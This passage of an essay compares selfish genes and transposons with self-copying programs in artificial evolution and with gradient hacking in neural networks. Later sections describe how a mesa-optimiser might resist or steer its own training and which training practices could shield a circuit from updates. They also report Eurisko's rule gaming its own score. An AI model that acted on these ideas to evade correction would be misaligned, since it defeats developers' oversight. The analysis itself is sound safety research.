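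But some drivers are much rarer than their transmission rates would suggest. The formula for drive in males predicts that at least two thirds of wild mice should have the t haplotype, but surveys find it in 0% to about 30% of them. SD typically has a frequency of 1–5% in fruit fly populations despite its nearly perfect transmission, according to *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*.

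Other genes help limit the spread of SD by suppressing it. Chang and colleagues inferred suppressors in 52 of 90 fly strains from North Carolina. SD's spread is also limited because males that carry it produce fewer sperm, and many males with two copies are sterile. The t haplotype is more puzzling, because biologists have found no clear suppressor of it despite many opportunities for one to evolve.

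According to the African study, one SD chromosome may repeatedly replace another while their total frequency stays at a few percent. Counting only the total would miss this competition between drivers.

### How transposons multiply

A transposon can multiply without killing rivals or moving disproportionately to one side of a dividing cell. Barbara McClintock discovered transposons in maize, where a mobile element she called *Activator* caused another, *Dissociation*, to break chromosomes.

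The cell transcribes a *copy-and-paste* transposon into RNA. An enzyme called reverse transcriptase then makes a DNA copy from the RNA, and the copy inserts itself elsewhere in the genome while the original stays in place.

*Cut-and-paste* transposons use the enzyme transposase, which cuts the element out of the chromosome and inserts it at another site. This alone doesn't change the number of copies. But if the cell has already duplicated that part of the chromosome, it can repair the gap by copying the matching site on the duplicate, which still contains the transposon. The cell then has both the moved copy and a restored one. The number also rises if the element jumps from DNA that the cell has already duplicated to a site it has not yet duplicated.

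Some transposons have no enzyme genes and in effect parasitize other transposons by using their enzymes. *Dissociation*, for instance, needs *Activator*. *The struggle for life of the genome's selfish architects* describes RNAs that the copying machinery of other transposons turns back into DNA so efficiently that a genome can contain up to a million copies.

In *The Population Dynamics of Transposable Elements* (1983), Brian and Deborah Charlesworth modelled the balance between copying, loss and selection. In a simplified form, for a population that mates at random, the change in the average number of copies per organism is approximately:

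Δn = n[u − v − g(n)]

- n is the average number of copies.
- u is the number of new copies that each copy produces per generation.
- v is the chance that the genome loses a given copy.
- g(n) is the proportion of its fitness that an organism loses by having one more copy.

The number of copies stays constant when u − v = g(n). For this balance to be stable, each further copy must do more harm than the last, or copying must slow down as copies accumulate. If neither happens, the transposon either disappears or multiplies without limit. Increasing harm is plausible because copies at different places can pair during meiosis and rearrange the chromosomes, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of copies.

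Suppose the copying rate u is only 0.001, v is 0.0001 and g(n) is 0.00001 × n. Copying is then enough to maintain 90 copies indefinitely, which makes an organism's fitness about 4% lower than with none.

The *P element*, a cut-and-paste transposon, entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another fly species within the past 100 years and spread through wild populations around the world. Laboratory stocks from flies caught earlier did not have it. When geneticists crossed wild males with females from these stocks, many of the offspring were sterile and had unusually many mutations. The opposite cross usually gave normal offspring, because mothers with the P element also pass on small RNAs that silence it. So the element spread even though it could badly damage the offspring of flies that had no defence against it.

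### Hickey's outcrossing condition

Donal Hickey's *Selfish DNA: A Sexually-Transmitted Nuclear Parasite* (1982) explains how a harmful transposon can spread. Suppose an organism with the transposon mates with one without it. In their offspring, the transposon copies itself onto the chromosomes from the other parent, so those offspring can pass it to all of their own offspring instead of half. This is the same as drive with k = 1, so a rare transposon spreads if 2(1 − c) is greater than 1, which means it can spread even if it reduces its carriers' fitness by almost half.

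This kind of spread depends on *outcrossing*, which is mating between different lineages. In a clonal line, offspring get their whole genome from one parent. All descendants of a carrier have the transposon and no descendants of a non-carrier do, so it can't spread to other lineages. If it reduces fitness by 1%, carriers become about 1% rarer each generation relative to non-carriers. Extra copies within the genome reduce the line's fitness further. A subnetwork in a weight file has the same limitation because it is copied with the rest of the file.

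Selfish DNA can spread by horizontal transmission instead of outcrossing. Orgel and Crick noted that it would spread faster if viruses carried it between individuals, provided it reached the cells that make eggs or sperm. The P element entered the species horizontally and then spread within it by ordinary mating.

López Hernández and colleagues tested the importance of outcrossing in fission yeast, which many biologists thought rarely outcrosses even though every strain tested has several *wtf* drivers. They measured mating with the inbreeding coefficient:

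F = 1 − (observed matings between different types) / (number expected if mating is random)

F is 0 under random mating and 1 if cells mate only with their own type. Researchers mixed cells of the same strain with green and red fluorescent labels and counted the matings within and between colours. The standard laboratory strain had an F of about 0.57, and several wild strains mated more randomly. Cells that were further apart mated more often within their own clone.

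The researchers then put *wtf4* in half of the cells and followed it through repeated rounds of mating. It spread in a population with an F of about 0.5, and spread faster in one where cells could not mate within their own clone and F was close to 0. Both results matched the model's predictions well in the early generations. The later generations are harder to interpret, because many cells lost their fluorescent labels and the green label itself reduced fitness. In the model, *wtf4* does not spread when F is 1, because spores with the gene never develop alongside spores without it.

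Outcrossing therefore doesn't have to be frequent for a driver to spread. If the driver doesn't otherwise reduce fitness, an F of 0.5 slows its spread but doesn't stop it. Genetic data suggest only 20–60 outcrossing events in the history that mixed the yeast's two main ancestral lineages. The true number is probably higher, because drivers kill many of the offspring that would show evidence of outcrossing.

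### What recent genomic work has changed

Geneticists used to find drivers mostly by luck, when a cross produced too many daughters or too many offspring with some visible trait. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* argues that they have missed many. A driver that has taken over a population no longer changes any ratio, because no competing variants remain. A driver with a 1% transmission advantage can have a large effect over many generations but is almost impossible to detect in a laboratory cross.

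The review therefore proposes searching genome sequences for signs of past drive, such as genes that have recently duplicated, evolve quickly and are active in the testes. This has worked at least once. The biologist Laurence Hurst predicted from such features that *Stellate*, a gene family on the fruit fly's X chromosome, was the remains of a driver, and later experiments confirmed that it can distort the sex ratio. Most candidates from the newer searches still need experimental tests, because ordinary adaptation can also cause rapid evolution.

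Sequencing has also shown that drivers and transposons can combine. In the fungus *Podospora*, two poison-and-antidote genes called *Spok3* and *Spok4* are inside a giant transposon, which biologists have found at four or more sites in the genome. Once a driver has taken over one site, it loses its advantage and starts to decay through mutation. If a transposon carries it to a site where rival chromosomes don't have it, it can drive again. *wtf* genes have also moved to new sites, and the family has lasted for more than 100 million years.

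Other drivers consist of several genes in one block. The t haplotype has five inversions (flipped stretches of chromosome) that stop it from exchanging segments with a normal chromosome. This keeps the driving genes together with the variant that protects them, but it also makes it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations from the block, so these mutations spread with the driver.

Even drivers with the same main gene can work differently. Edvalson and colleagues compared two SD chromosomes that both have the extra *RanGAP*. Testes from flies carrying one of them contained unusually few small RNAs from the *Responder* target, and making the flies produce more RNA from the target weakened the drive. In flies carrying the other chromosome, the small RNAs were not depleted and the same treatment did not weaken the drive.

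## Selfish programs in artificial evolution, and the conditions they needed

Self-serving code has appeared in several computer experiments without anyone planning it. Researchers can record every copy in these experiments and rerun them with part of the process switched off, which is rarely possible with a genome.

### A rule that claimed credit

One early case arose in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko applied rules of thumb to look for discoveries in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It also wrote new rules, and it scored every rule for its worth. One of the first rules it wrote soon had almost the highest possible score, 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but then found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

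Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so a rule could also have altered any safeguard he put there. The eventual fix was a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify.

The rule is an example of credit theft, which can also happen in other rule-based learners, but it was not a replicator because Eurisko copied only its name. A good record could lead Eurisko to write variants of a rule, so the stolen credit might eventually have led to variants of this one, but Lenat's account of the episode mentions none.

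### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, which Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, is a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long and only copied itself, and put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra introduced copying errors by flipping about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was about 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and the most error-prone.

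Ray designed the first replicator in Tierra, but the parasites arose by mutation. Programs in Tierra find their own parts by searching for short patterns. In the first program, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. A single bit flip changed 1100 to 1110. The mutant then measured its length only as far as the altered pattern, so it produced offspring of 45 instructions with no copying procedure.

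These offspring could still reproduce near a complete program. Tierra stopped programs from writing over one another but let them read and run one another's code. When a parasite searched for 1100, which it did not contain, the search continued into the neighbouring memory, generally for up to 200–400 instructions. If the search reached a complete program, the parasite used that program's copying procedure to copy itself. The transposon *Dissociation* depends on *Activator* in much the same way.

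The parasites competed with their neighbours for space but did not damage them directly. Some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these programs, the parasite reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas parasites and the original program could coexist indefinitely. Other programs, called *hyper-parasites*, evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure did not return control to the parasite, and the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

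Evolution also produced both shorter and longer programs. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to arise had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program, while the largest had more than 23,000.

### Repeated code in genetic programming

In *genetic programming*, unlike in Tierra, a computer breeds programs to perform a task. It tests a population of programs, keeps the better ones and combines them by *crossover*, which replaces a stretch of one program with a stretch of another. Crossover can therefore copy a piece of code without the rest of its program. Programs bred this way often grow very long and fill with code that doesn't affect their output.

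Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, used the Price equation and a mathematical model to argue that blocks of code become replicators in their own right. A block multiplies according to its "constructional fitness", the chance that adding it to a program makes the program better, which can differ from the quality of the programs that already contain it. A block found in mediocre programs can spread more widely than one found in excellent programs if the first improves one in ten of the programs that receive it and the second breaks almost all of them.

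Langdon and Banzhaf (2005), in *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes*, looked for repeated code in programs bred to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The programs started with an average of seven instructions, and the longest soon approached the limit of 500. They contained many repeated sequences, some made up of shorter repeats. A second system, which bred programs to predict whether a protein belongs in the cell nucleus, also produced repeats.

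As a control, Langdon and Banzhaf inserted random instructions in place of the other parent's code. The repeats did not appear, which suggests that they come from copying existing code. But the control also affected program length, because about 21 random instructions are enough to overwrite all eight of a program's inputs, so long insertions usually ruin it. Langdon and Banzhaf calculated that this would keep programs to about 84 instructions, leaving less room for repeats.

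They also turned selection off by choosing the winners at random. Programs then stayed short under one version of crossover. But they still grew under another version, which sometimes adds code at the end without removing any, so growth alone is not evidence of selection.

These experiments don't show that any repeated sequence is selfish. Crossover cuts programs at random points, so a sequence can't make crossover copy it more often. It can become more common by doing less harm, or more good, to the programs that receive it, but that serves the host's objective.

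### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first copying procedure, and genetic programming has one built in. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether a copying procedure could arise by itself. Each run started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, two of which copied a byte. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves. Either half could overwrite itself or the other. The programs had no task, and nothing outside them rewarded copying.

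The researchers detected replicators indirectly, by measuring how far a compression program could shrink the soup, after allowing for how common each byte was. Random bytes hardly compress, while a soup full of copies compresses well. They made 1,000 runs of each of four kinds:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
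| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The short runs test whether replicators were there from the start. Even a handwritten replicator took over in only 22% of runs, so some early replicators probably died out before anyone could detect them. If random replicators survive about as well as the handwritten one, dividing 0.3% by 22% suggests that about 1.4% of random soups contained one at the start, which is still far below 40%. Random mutation was not necessary either, so most replicators must have come from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

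Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can be a replicator, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25. When they put one of these into a soup, its copies often took over. But no replicator arose in the unseeded soups, even after billions of executions.

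### Copying at the expense of useful work

A follow-up from July 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks. It started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided among 32 niches, each with its own formula to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs had a 70–100% chance of a turn in each epoch, depending on how long the calculation took. Other programs had a 30% chance. A turn only let a program run beside a partner, so to reproduce, it also needed code that would copy it into the partner's half of the memory.

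The first replicators to take over, called Load–Push, copy two bytes at a time without a loop, so their copying code fills all 32 bytes. As they spread, the population solved fewer tasks. Programs that solved their task got 2.3 to 3.3 times as many turns, but the extra turns did not save those that couldn't copy themselves.

More compact replicators later displaced Load–Push. They used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for calculation. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew. These replicators also took over in runs without tasks, but more slowly. Their advantage there was that mutations were less likely to break them.

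The researchers then removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives from the language. Programs instead evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. In runs with tasks, this loop consistently replaced Load–Push. In runs without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

Even compact copying code took up space that programs could otherwise use for calculation. In another control, populations solved more of the harder tasks when the computer did all the copying.

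### When selection counts only speed

Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the first of the self-copying texts that train Hintze's small language models. This replicator was therefore also planted, but no one designed its mutations.

In the main experiment, models copied the starting text badly, and only 5.5% of offspring were exact copies. Each of 100 models had the same amount of computing and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. A random draw from all the offspring formed the next generation. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

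An earlier run chose parents in proportion to their speed, defined as one divided by the amount of computation used in training, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant with ruined settings barely trained its model, so it used almost no computation and was selected in 99 of the 100 parent draws. If the other 99 models used similar amounts of computation, the mutant must have used about a ten-thousandth as much as each of them. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

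Selection for speed doesn't always end this way. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, ran up to 16 programs at a time, each of which trained a neural network to write out the program's own code. Over 500 programs, the average time to make a copy fell from 175 to 41 seconds. A program had offspring only after its network reproduced the code correctly, so it gained nothing by skipping the training.

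Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happened to text that was not under selection. One text included a story of 2,141 bytes that had no effect on the model. Over about 300 steps the story lost its title and shrank to 1,282 bytes, although selection may have favoured the shortening because it reduced the resources needed for copying. In another lineage, 26 of 100 lines of facts changed. A third lineage was selected only for how well it controlled a simple game of catching falling blocks. It played perfectly by step 107, but a mutation in the copying code had doubled the resources needed to make a copy.

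When copying is inexact, a component that helps neither its host nor its own copying tends to decay. If a useless component stays intact for a long time despite copying errors, something is probably maintaining it.

### Five conditions

The definition of a selfish component and the Price equation together give five conditions for one to spread through a population of hosts:

1. **Separate copying.** Something copies the component without the rest of its host. Otherwise the second term of the Price equation is zero.
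2. **Inheritance.** Differences between variants carry over into the copies, as in any replicator.
3. **Influence.** The component affects its own copying, which a hitchhiker does not.
4. **Movement.** The component can get from one host to another. Otherwise it stays in the lineage where it arose, as in Hickey's argument about transposons and outcrossing.
5. **Speed.** Copying inside hosts outpaces selection on the hosts. In the Price equation, E(wΔp) must be greater than −Cov(w, p).

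Checking the cases requires deciding what the host is. For programs that share a memory or a soup, the whole collection counts as the host in the table, and each program counts as a component.

| Case | Separate copying | Inheritance | Influence | Movement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's rule | No, only its name | No | On its score | No | No copying |
| Tierra's parasites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only one host | No selection on hosts |
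| Repeated code in genetic programming | Yes, by crossover | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Replicators in *Computational Life* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only one host | No selection on hosts |
| Load–Push, with each niche as a host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No selection on hosts, but it spread despite extra turns for useful programs |
| Hintze's sterile mutant | Yes | No | Yes, by being cheap | Only one host | No selection on hosts |

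No case fully meets all five conditions. Load–Push comes closest, since it displaced useful programs that had more turns. But no experiment shows a component gaining an advantage inside its hosts while selection among hosts works against it, as happens with drive genes in mice and flies.

### Which conditions are necessary

Separate copying is necessary, and it requires a way for code in one place to affect what gets written in another. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, proved that computing power can't make up for the lack of one. They designed a row of cells, updated by fixed rules, in which moving units can carry out any computation. A unit halts if it meets another unit or enters a cell that another has marked. No pattern in this system can keep producing active copies of itself. A very capable model would be similarly limited if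 it couldn't write to anything that another model reads.

A selfish program also needs inheritance to spread, but it doesn't need continuing variation. The sterile mutant was chosen as the parent in nearly every draw but left no lasting descendants, because its offspring did not inherit a working text. In another of Hintze's experiments, each model wrote out a program that copied and mutated the weights it passed on. In 12 populations, a stray comment mark disabled the line that made the mutations. The models then copied themselves perfectly, so they could still multiply but could no longer adapt. A self-copying note that agents paste exactly could likewise spread without improving.

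A selfish component must, by definition, influence its own copying, but it doesn't have to contain any copying code. Tierra's parasites only needed to find and use another program's copying procedure. They never had to write over their neighbours, so Tierra's write protection did not stop them.

Movement matters only when there are several hosts, because a replicator can take over a single shared memory without moving between hosts. Blocking movement between hosts also hinders useful components. In the July 2026 soup, programs normally drew 5% of their partners from the whole population instead of from their neighbours. When the researchers reduced this to zero, the populations solved only linear formulas. Raising it to 50% also reduced the number of tasks they solved.

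A selfish component has to spread faster than selection can remove it only if it harms its hosts and something selects among them. If nobody compared an agent team's results with those of other teams, a harmful note in that team would not face this limit. Even strong selection among hosts may act too late to save a particular host. The sterile mutant destroyed its population in a single generation, and a rival population could have taken that population's place but not saved it.

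A selfish component may not arise even where the conditions would let it spread. Hand-written SUBLEQ replicators spread readily, but none appeared from random code. Tierra's parasite needed only one flipped bit, because Ray had already supplied a copying procedure that it could use. Agent systems are more like Tierra, because an agent that can follow written instructions and save files can already copy a note. A change of wording might therefore be enough to make an ordinary note selfish.

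## Subnetworks inside one model trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes weights in place rather than copying them, so a subnetwork in ordinary training is not a replicator. But subnetworks do grow stronger or weaker, and one that grows stronger accounts for more of the model's behaviour, much as a successful gene variant spreads through a population. The closest thing to a selfish component inside a single model would be a part that gains or keeps its strength through an effect on training other than lowering the loss. This would be a kind of *gradient hacking*, in which a trained model, or a part of one, influences how training changes it.

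### The argument from imperfect search

The essay *Demons in Imperfect Search* uses a fable to argue that such parts could arise. A ball rolls down a hilly landscape, where each position is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. When two bumps beside its path push it in different directions, the ball continues alongside the one that pushes harder. It eventually ends up in a narrow, nearly flat valley with high walls, far above the lowest ground, among bumps that steer it very effectively. The essay calls these self-perpetuating bumps *demons*.

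The argument behind the fable has four premises. The first two, that training is an optimisation process and that its search is imperfect, are uncontroversial. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current position, so it can't detect a steep drop behind a small bump. The third premise is that something in the landscape can exploit this by keeping the search away from better settings. The fourth is that this exploitation can reinforce itself if the landscape is rich enough, because structures that steer the search well come to steer more of it, which amounts to a second optimisation process with different goals from the first.

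The essay supports the last two premises with examples from outside computing. Some early chemicals happened to promote reactions that made more of those chemicals, and this feedback led to life. Drive genes increase their own chances of being inherited. Managers do things that make them look good, such as changing how the company evaluates its managers. But the ball in the fable passes one bump after another, and unlike chemicals and genes, the bumps don't multiply.

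Some readers asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local optimum. One mentioned Eurisko's credit-claiming rule and guessed that it would have repeated the same trick forever without getting better at it. The reply was that a search can fall into the first pit it meets without comparing pits, whereas the bumps in the fable compete, and the ball systematically ends up with the ones that steer it better. This only works if a bump that steers well now tends to steer well later, so a landscape of unrelated noise would probably contain no demons. What else a landscape needs for demons to appear remained an open question.

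Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not an optimiser, and that demons would have to reinforce themselves deliberately. Drive genes spread without deliberate choice, so the second point fails, but the first is a good one because feedback can strengthen a pattern that has no competitors, without any selection. A third commenter pointed out that engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint or restart from new random weights, so a demon can waste their computing time but can't trap them permanently.

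### A landscape built to produce a demon

One reader of the essay wrote a small program to see whether a demon would form. The ball in it minimises this loss:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼSⱼ(x), with j running from 1 to 16

The first term rewards steady movement along x₀. Each Sⱼ is a repeating pattern of hills made from five random waves, and ε is only 0.0025, so the hills are shallow at first. The coordinate xⱼ sets the height of pattern j, which makes feedback possible. If the hills of pattern 7 deflect the ball towards larger x₇, pattern 7 grows taller and deflects the ball more strongly.

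The ball started at zero and took 5,000 noisy steps. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly. From about step 4,000, the ball was stuck in a local valley.

The programmer acknowledged that the model was contrived, because its formula guarantees that moving along xⱼ strengthens pattern j. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can stop gradient descent from making progress, but it doesn't show that the feedback occurs in the loss of a real network.

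It is also doubtful that selection took place. Another reader reran the program with only one hill pattern and still saw the demon, even though a single pattern has no others to outcompete. The programmer found that some random starting patterns did not produce a demon in the one-pattern version, and took this as evidence that selection still mattered. But in the programmer's example, the ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀, so they could not deflect the ball. Such an alignment is very unlikely with more patterns. The ball may just get caught on the first slanted ridge it meets, which would explain the results of both versions.

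The way the program computed its steps may have contributed too. It scaled the slope to a fixed length before adding noise, so as the hills became steeper, more of each step went sideways and less went along x₀.

### Gradient hacking with and without a goal

A gradient hacker might have a goal, because training might produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a model or part of a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. If it predicted that training would change its goal, it could adjust its performance to steer those changes. The closest biological comparison is cancer, in which a line of cells escapes the controls on its growth and is then selected for its ability to evade the immune system.

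A circuit without any goal might also resist training because some property of it keeps updates from rewriting it while the circuits around it change. Such a circuit resembles a drive gene more than a tumour, and it seems most likely to arise where something shields part of the network from updates. Organisms limit alliances between selfish genes by reshuffling genes every generation. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart, though dropout, which switches off random units during training, may be a partial substitute.

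*Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, an April 2022 essay, considers a natural process that does harm without a goal. Peahens may first have preferred large tails because only fit males could carry them, or just by chance. Females who chose large-tailed males had large-tailed sons, who attracted more mates, so tails grew until their disadvantages outweighed the advantage in mating. The essay concludes that this is not gradient hacking, because no agent chose the trait, and notes that gradient descent has no comparable population. It nevertheless suggests that local search alone might be enough to produce demons.

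The same essay lists three ways a mesa-optimiser might interfere with training. It could add a penalty that hides the benefit of changes that go against its objective, or withhold good performance until a change that serves its objective happens. In reinforcement learning, it could also choose which situations it encounters. The first two would have to work through the slope of the loss, so whether they are possible depends on how gradient descent responds to that slope.

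### The replicator equation inside gradient descent

In a simple case, gradient descent follows the same equation as natural selection, with usefulness in the place of fitness. Suppose a model adds up the outputs of several subnetworks, and subnetwork i contributes with strength wᵢ. Its signal passes through two weights in a row, aᵢ and bᵢ, which start equal and positive, so wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ = aᵢ². Let gᵢ be its marginal usefulness, meaning how fast the loss falls as wᵢ rises:

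gᵢ = −∂L/∂wᵢ

If the optimiser's steps are so small that the weights change continuously, which is known as *gradient flow*, the chain rule gives:

daᵢ/dt = gᵢbᵢ and dbᵢ/dt = gᵢaᵢ

The two weights start equal and change at the same rate, so they stay equal. The strength changes at the rate:

dwᵢ/dt = bᵢ(daᵢ/dt) + aᵢ(dbᵢ/dt) = gᵢ(bᵢ² + aᵢ²) = 2wᵢgᵢ

So strength grows in proportion to itself, as a population does. If pᵢ is the subnetwork's share of the total strength and ḡ is the average usefulness, weighted by share, then:

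dpᵢ/dt = 2pᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

This is the *replicator equation*, a standard description of natural selection, with 2gᵢ as fitness. More generally, *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) proves that gradient descent on squared weights matches a multiplicative learning rule called exponentiated gradient. If the strengths must add up to one, that rule has the form of the replicator equation.

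Suppose three subnetworks each start with a strength of 0.1, and their usefulness stays at 0.5, 0.25 and 0. After two units of time, their strengths are 0.74, 0.27 and 0.10. The useless subnetwork is as strong as before, but its share of the total strength has fallen from 33% to 9%. Its share could rise only if the others were shrinking.

Training often includes *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If decay removes a fraction λ of each weight per unit of time, the equation becomes dwᵢ/dt = 2wᵢ(gᵢ − λ). A useless subnetwork then shrinks exponentially, and a subnetwork grows only if its usefulness exceeds λ.

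The same assumptions also determine what happens to the loss:

dL/dt = −Σ gᵢ(dwᵢ/dt) = −2Σ wᵢgᵢ²

This is never positive, so no subnetwork can grow in a way that increases the loss. Drive genes do the equivalent when they spread while average fitness falls. Natural selection is not guaranteed to prevent this, and *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the replicator equation follows a gradient only in special cases, of which gradient flow on a fixed loss is always one.

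Poison-and-antidote genes illustrate the difference. In fission yeast, spores inherit the poison and the antidote as one gene, so selection can't keep the antidote and discard the poison. Gradient descent adjusts their equivalents in a model separately. Suppose one subnetwork adds an error of strength P to the output and another cancels it with strength Q, so that the loss is ½(P − Q)². While P is larger than Q, gradient descent weakens the poison and strengthens the antidote. Once they are equal, both gradients are zero, and the pair could persist harmlessly. But weight decay shrinks the product PQ at a rate of 4λ, so both disappear.

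Threats don't work against gradient descent for a similar reason. Suppose part of the network would ruin the output if training changed that part by more than a certain amount. The optimiser calculates only the effect of a tiny change, so the threat would not affect the update. The optimiser would make the change, the loss would jump, and later steps would repair the damage. Nor can a part bargain by performing badly now in return for better results later, because plain gradient descent keeps no record of earlier losses. Many optimisers add momentum, a running average of recent slopes, but those slopes also come from the loss.

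If one part does distort another part's output, the optimiser changes the weights inside that part, the connections into and out of it, and the weights that make other parts respond to it, all in the same step. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a discussion on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, whose members tried to build a gradient hacker by hand. They found no good example and no proof that one is impossible.

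Research on tamper resistance provides good but indirect evidence that gradient hacking is hard for current models when humans supply the training examples. Developers have tried to find weights whose safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning. One method, TAR, searches for them directly by simulating fine-tuning attacks, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still undo its protection. The task should be harder for a gradient hacker, which could act only through the model's own calculations and outputs, while these developers control the whole training process. However, someone may yet find a tamper-resistance method that works.

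### When the equation is only approximate

The exact replicator form depends on how the network is built. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) gives a general condition on how weights combine that makes gradient flow equivalent to a *mirror flow*, a family of learning rules that includes the multiplicative rule above. But according to *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026), even a fully connected network with two linear layers has no plain mirror flow, although it follows a modified version with suitable starting weights.

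How fast a subnetwork grows also depends on the optimiser. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) derives different flows for optimisers that measure the length of a step differently. One extreme optimiser uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight the same distance. In the two-weight model this gives dwᵢ/dt = 2√wᵢ for every useful subnetwork, so a barely useful one grows as fast as a very useful one of the same size.

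These complications change how quickly useful parts grow relative to one another, but they don't change the conclusion about the loss. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of its squared slopes with respect to each weight, whatever the architecture. With continuous sign-based updates, it falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of those slopes.

Real optimisers take finite steps. With a learning rate η, one step multiplies a subnetwork's strength by (1 + ηgᵢ)², while continuous growth would multiply it by e^(2ηgᵢ). If ηgᵢ is 0.1, the factors are 1.210 and 1.221. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) makes the same comparison and finds that the finite-step version always falls strictly short of the multiplicative rule. Amid and Warmuth leave open the question of when the two stay close in general. A step that is too long can also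 overshoot a low point and increase the loss, so the loss is not guaranteed to fall when steps are large.

Noise in training can strengthen or weaken a useless subnetwork by chance. The optimiser estimates each slope from a small batch of examples, so the subnetwork may look slightly helpful in one batch and slightly harmful in the next. Suppose ηgᵢ is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Each step then multiplies the subnetwork's strength by 1.21 or 0.81. These factors average 1.01, but their product is 0.98, so after 100 evenly split steps the strength has fallen to 37% of its starting value. Most useless subnetworks shrink this way while a few grow, much as harmless mutations drift in a small population. A subnetwork that is rarely active would avoid most of this noise and last longer without doing anything useful.

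Several engineering practices could also protect a part from updates:

- Engineers *clip* unusually large gradients to keep training stable. A part with very large weights might take a long time to remove if clipping kept every step small.
- Gradient descent is slow in badly shaped regions of the landscape, where a harmful part could survive for much of a training run.
- Some architectures block the gradient at certain points, so nothing behind the block receives a correction by that route.
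- The optimiser averages over a batch, so a part that did harm on some examples and equal good on others would receive no net push.

Engineers know where they block gradients, can log how often clipping occurs, and can examine the shape of the loss landscape. Cancellation within batches would be harder to notice, but a part would have to keep its good and bad effects balanced as the batches changed.

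### Competition between useful parts

Useful parts do compete during training, and luck can determine which of them win. Two equally useful subnetworks keep the same ratio of strengths in the two-weight model. With three equal weights in a row, the growth equation becomes:

dwᵢ/dt = 3wᵢ^(4/3)gᵢ

Growth per unit of strength now increases with strength, so a subnetwork that starts stronger increases its relative lead. If two equally useful subnetworks start at strengths of 0.2 and 0.1, and gᵢ is 1 for one unit of time, they end at 2.79 and 0.65, and the ratio between them rises from 2 to 4.3.

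*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes competition of this kind in small networks that learned addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 numbers, 58 + 3 = 2. The networks added by arranging the numbers in circles. There are 29 possible circles, which differ in the order of the numbers and are mathematically equivalent. The random starting weights contained faint traces of all of them, but only three to five survived training.

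A circle's starting size correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. When the researchers resized single circles before training, those made much larger than the rest survived nearly every time, and those made much smaller rarely did. Circles that grew quickly, or shrank slowly, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using starting size and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. A follow-up, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), proves for a similar network that the starting values determine which circle comes to dominate a given neuron.

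This is a case of parts that reinforce themselves without a designer, but the surviving circles are not selfish. They grow because they lower the loss, and chance only determines which of the equivalent circles perform the task. They also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network could not do the task. Keeping two left the loss considerably higher than keeping three, which brought it almost to zero. In equations fitted to the circles' growth, some pairs helped each other and others competed.

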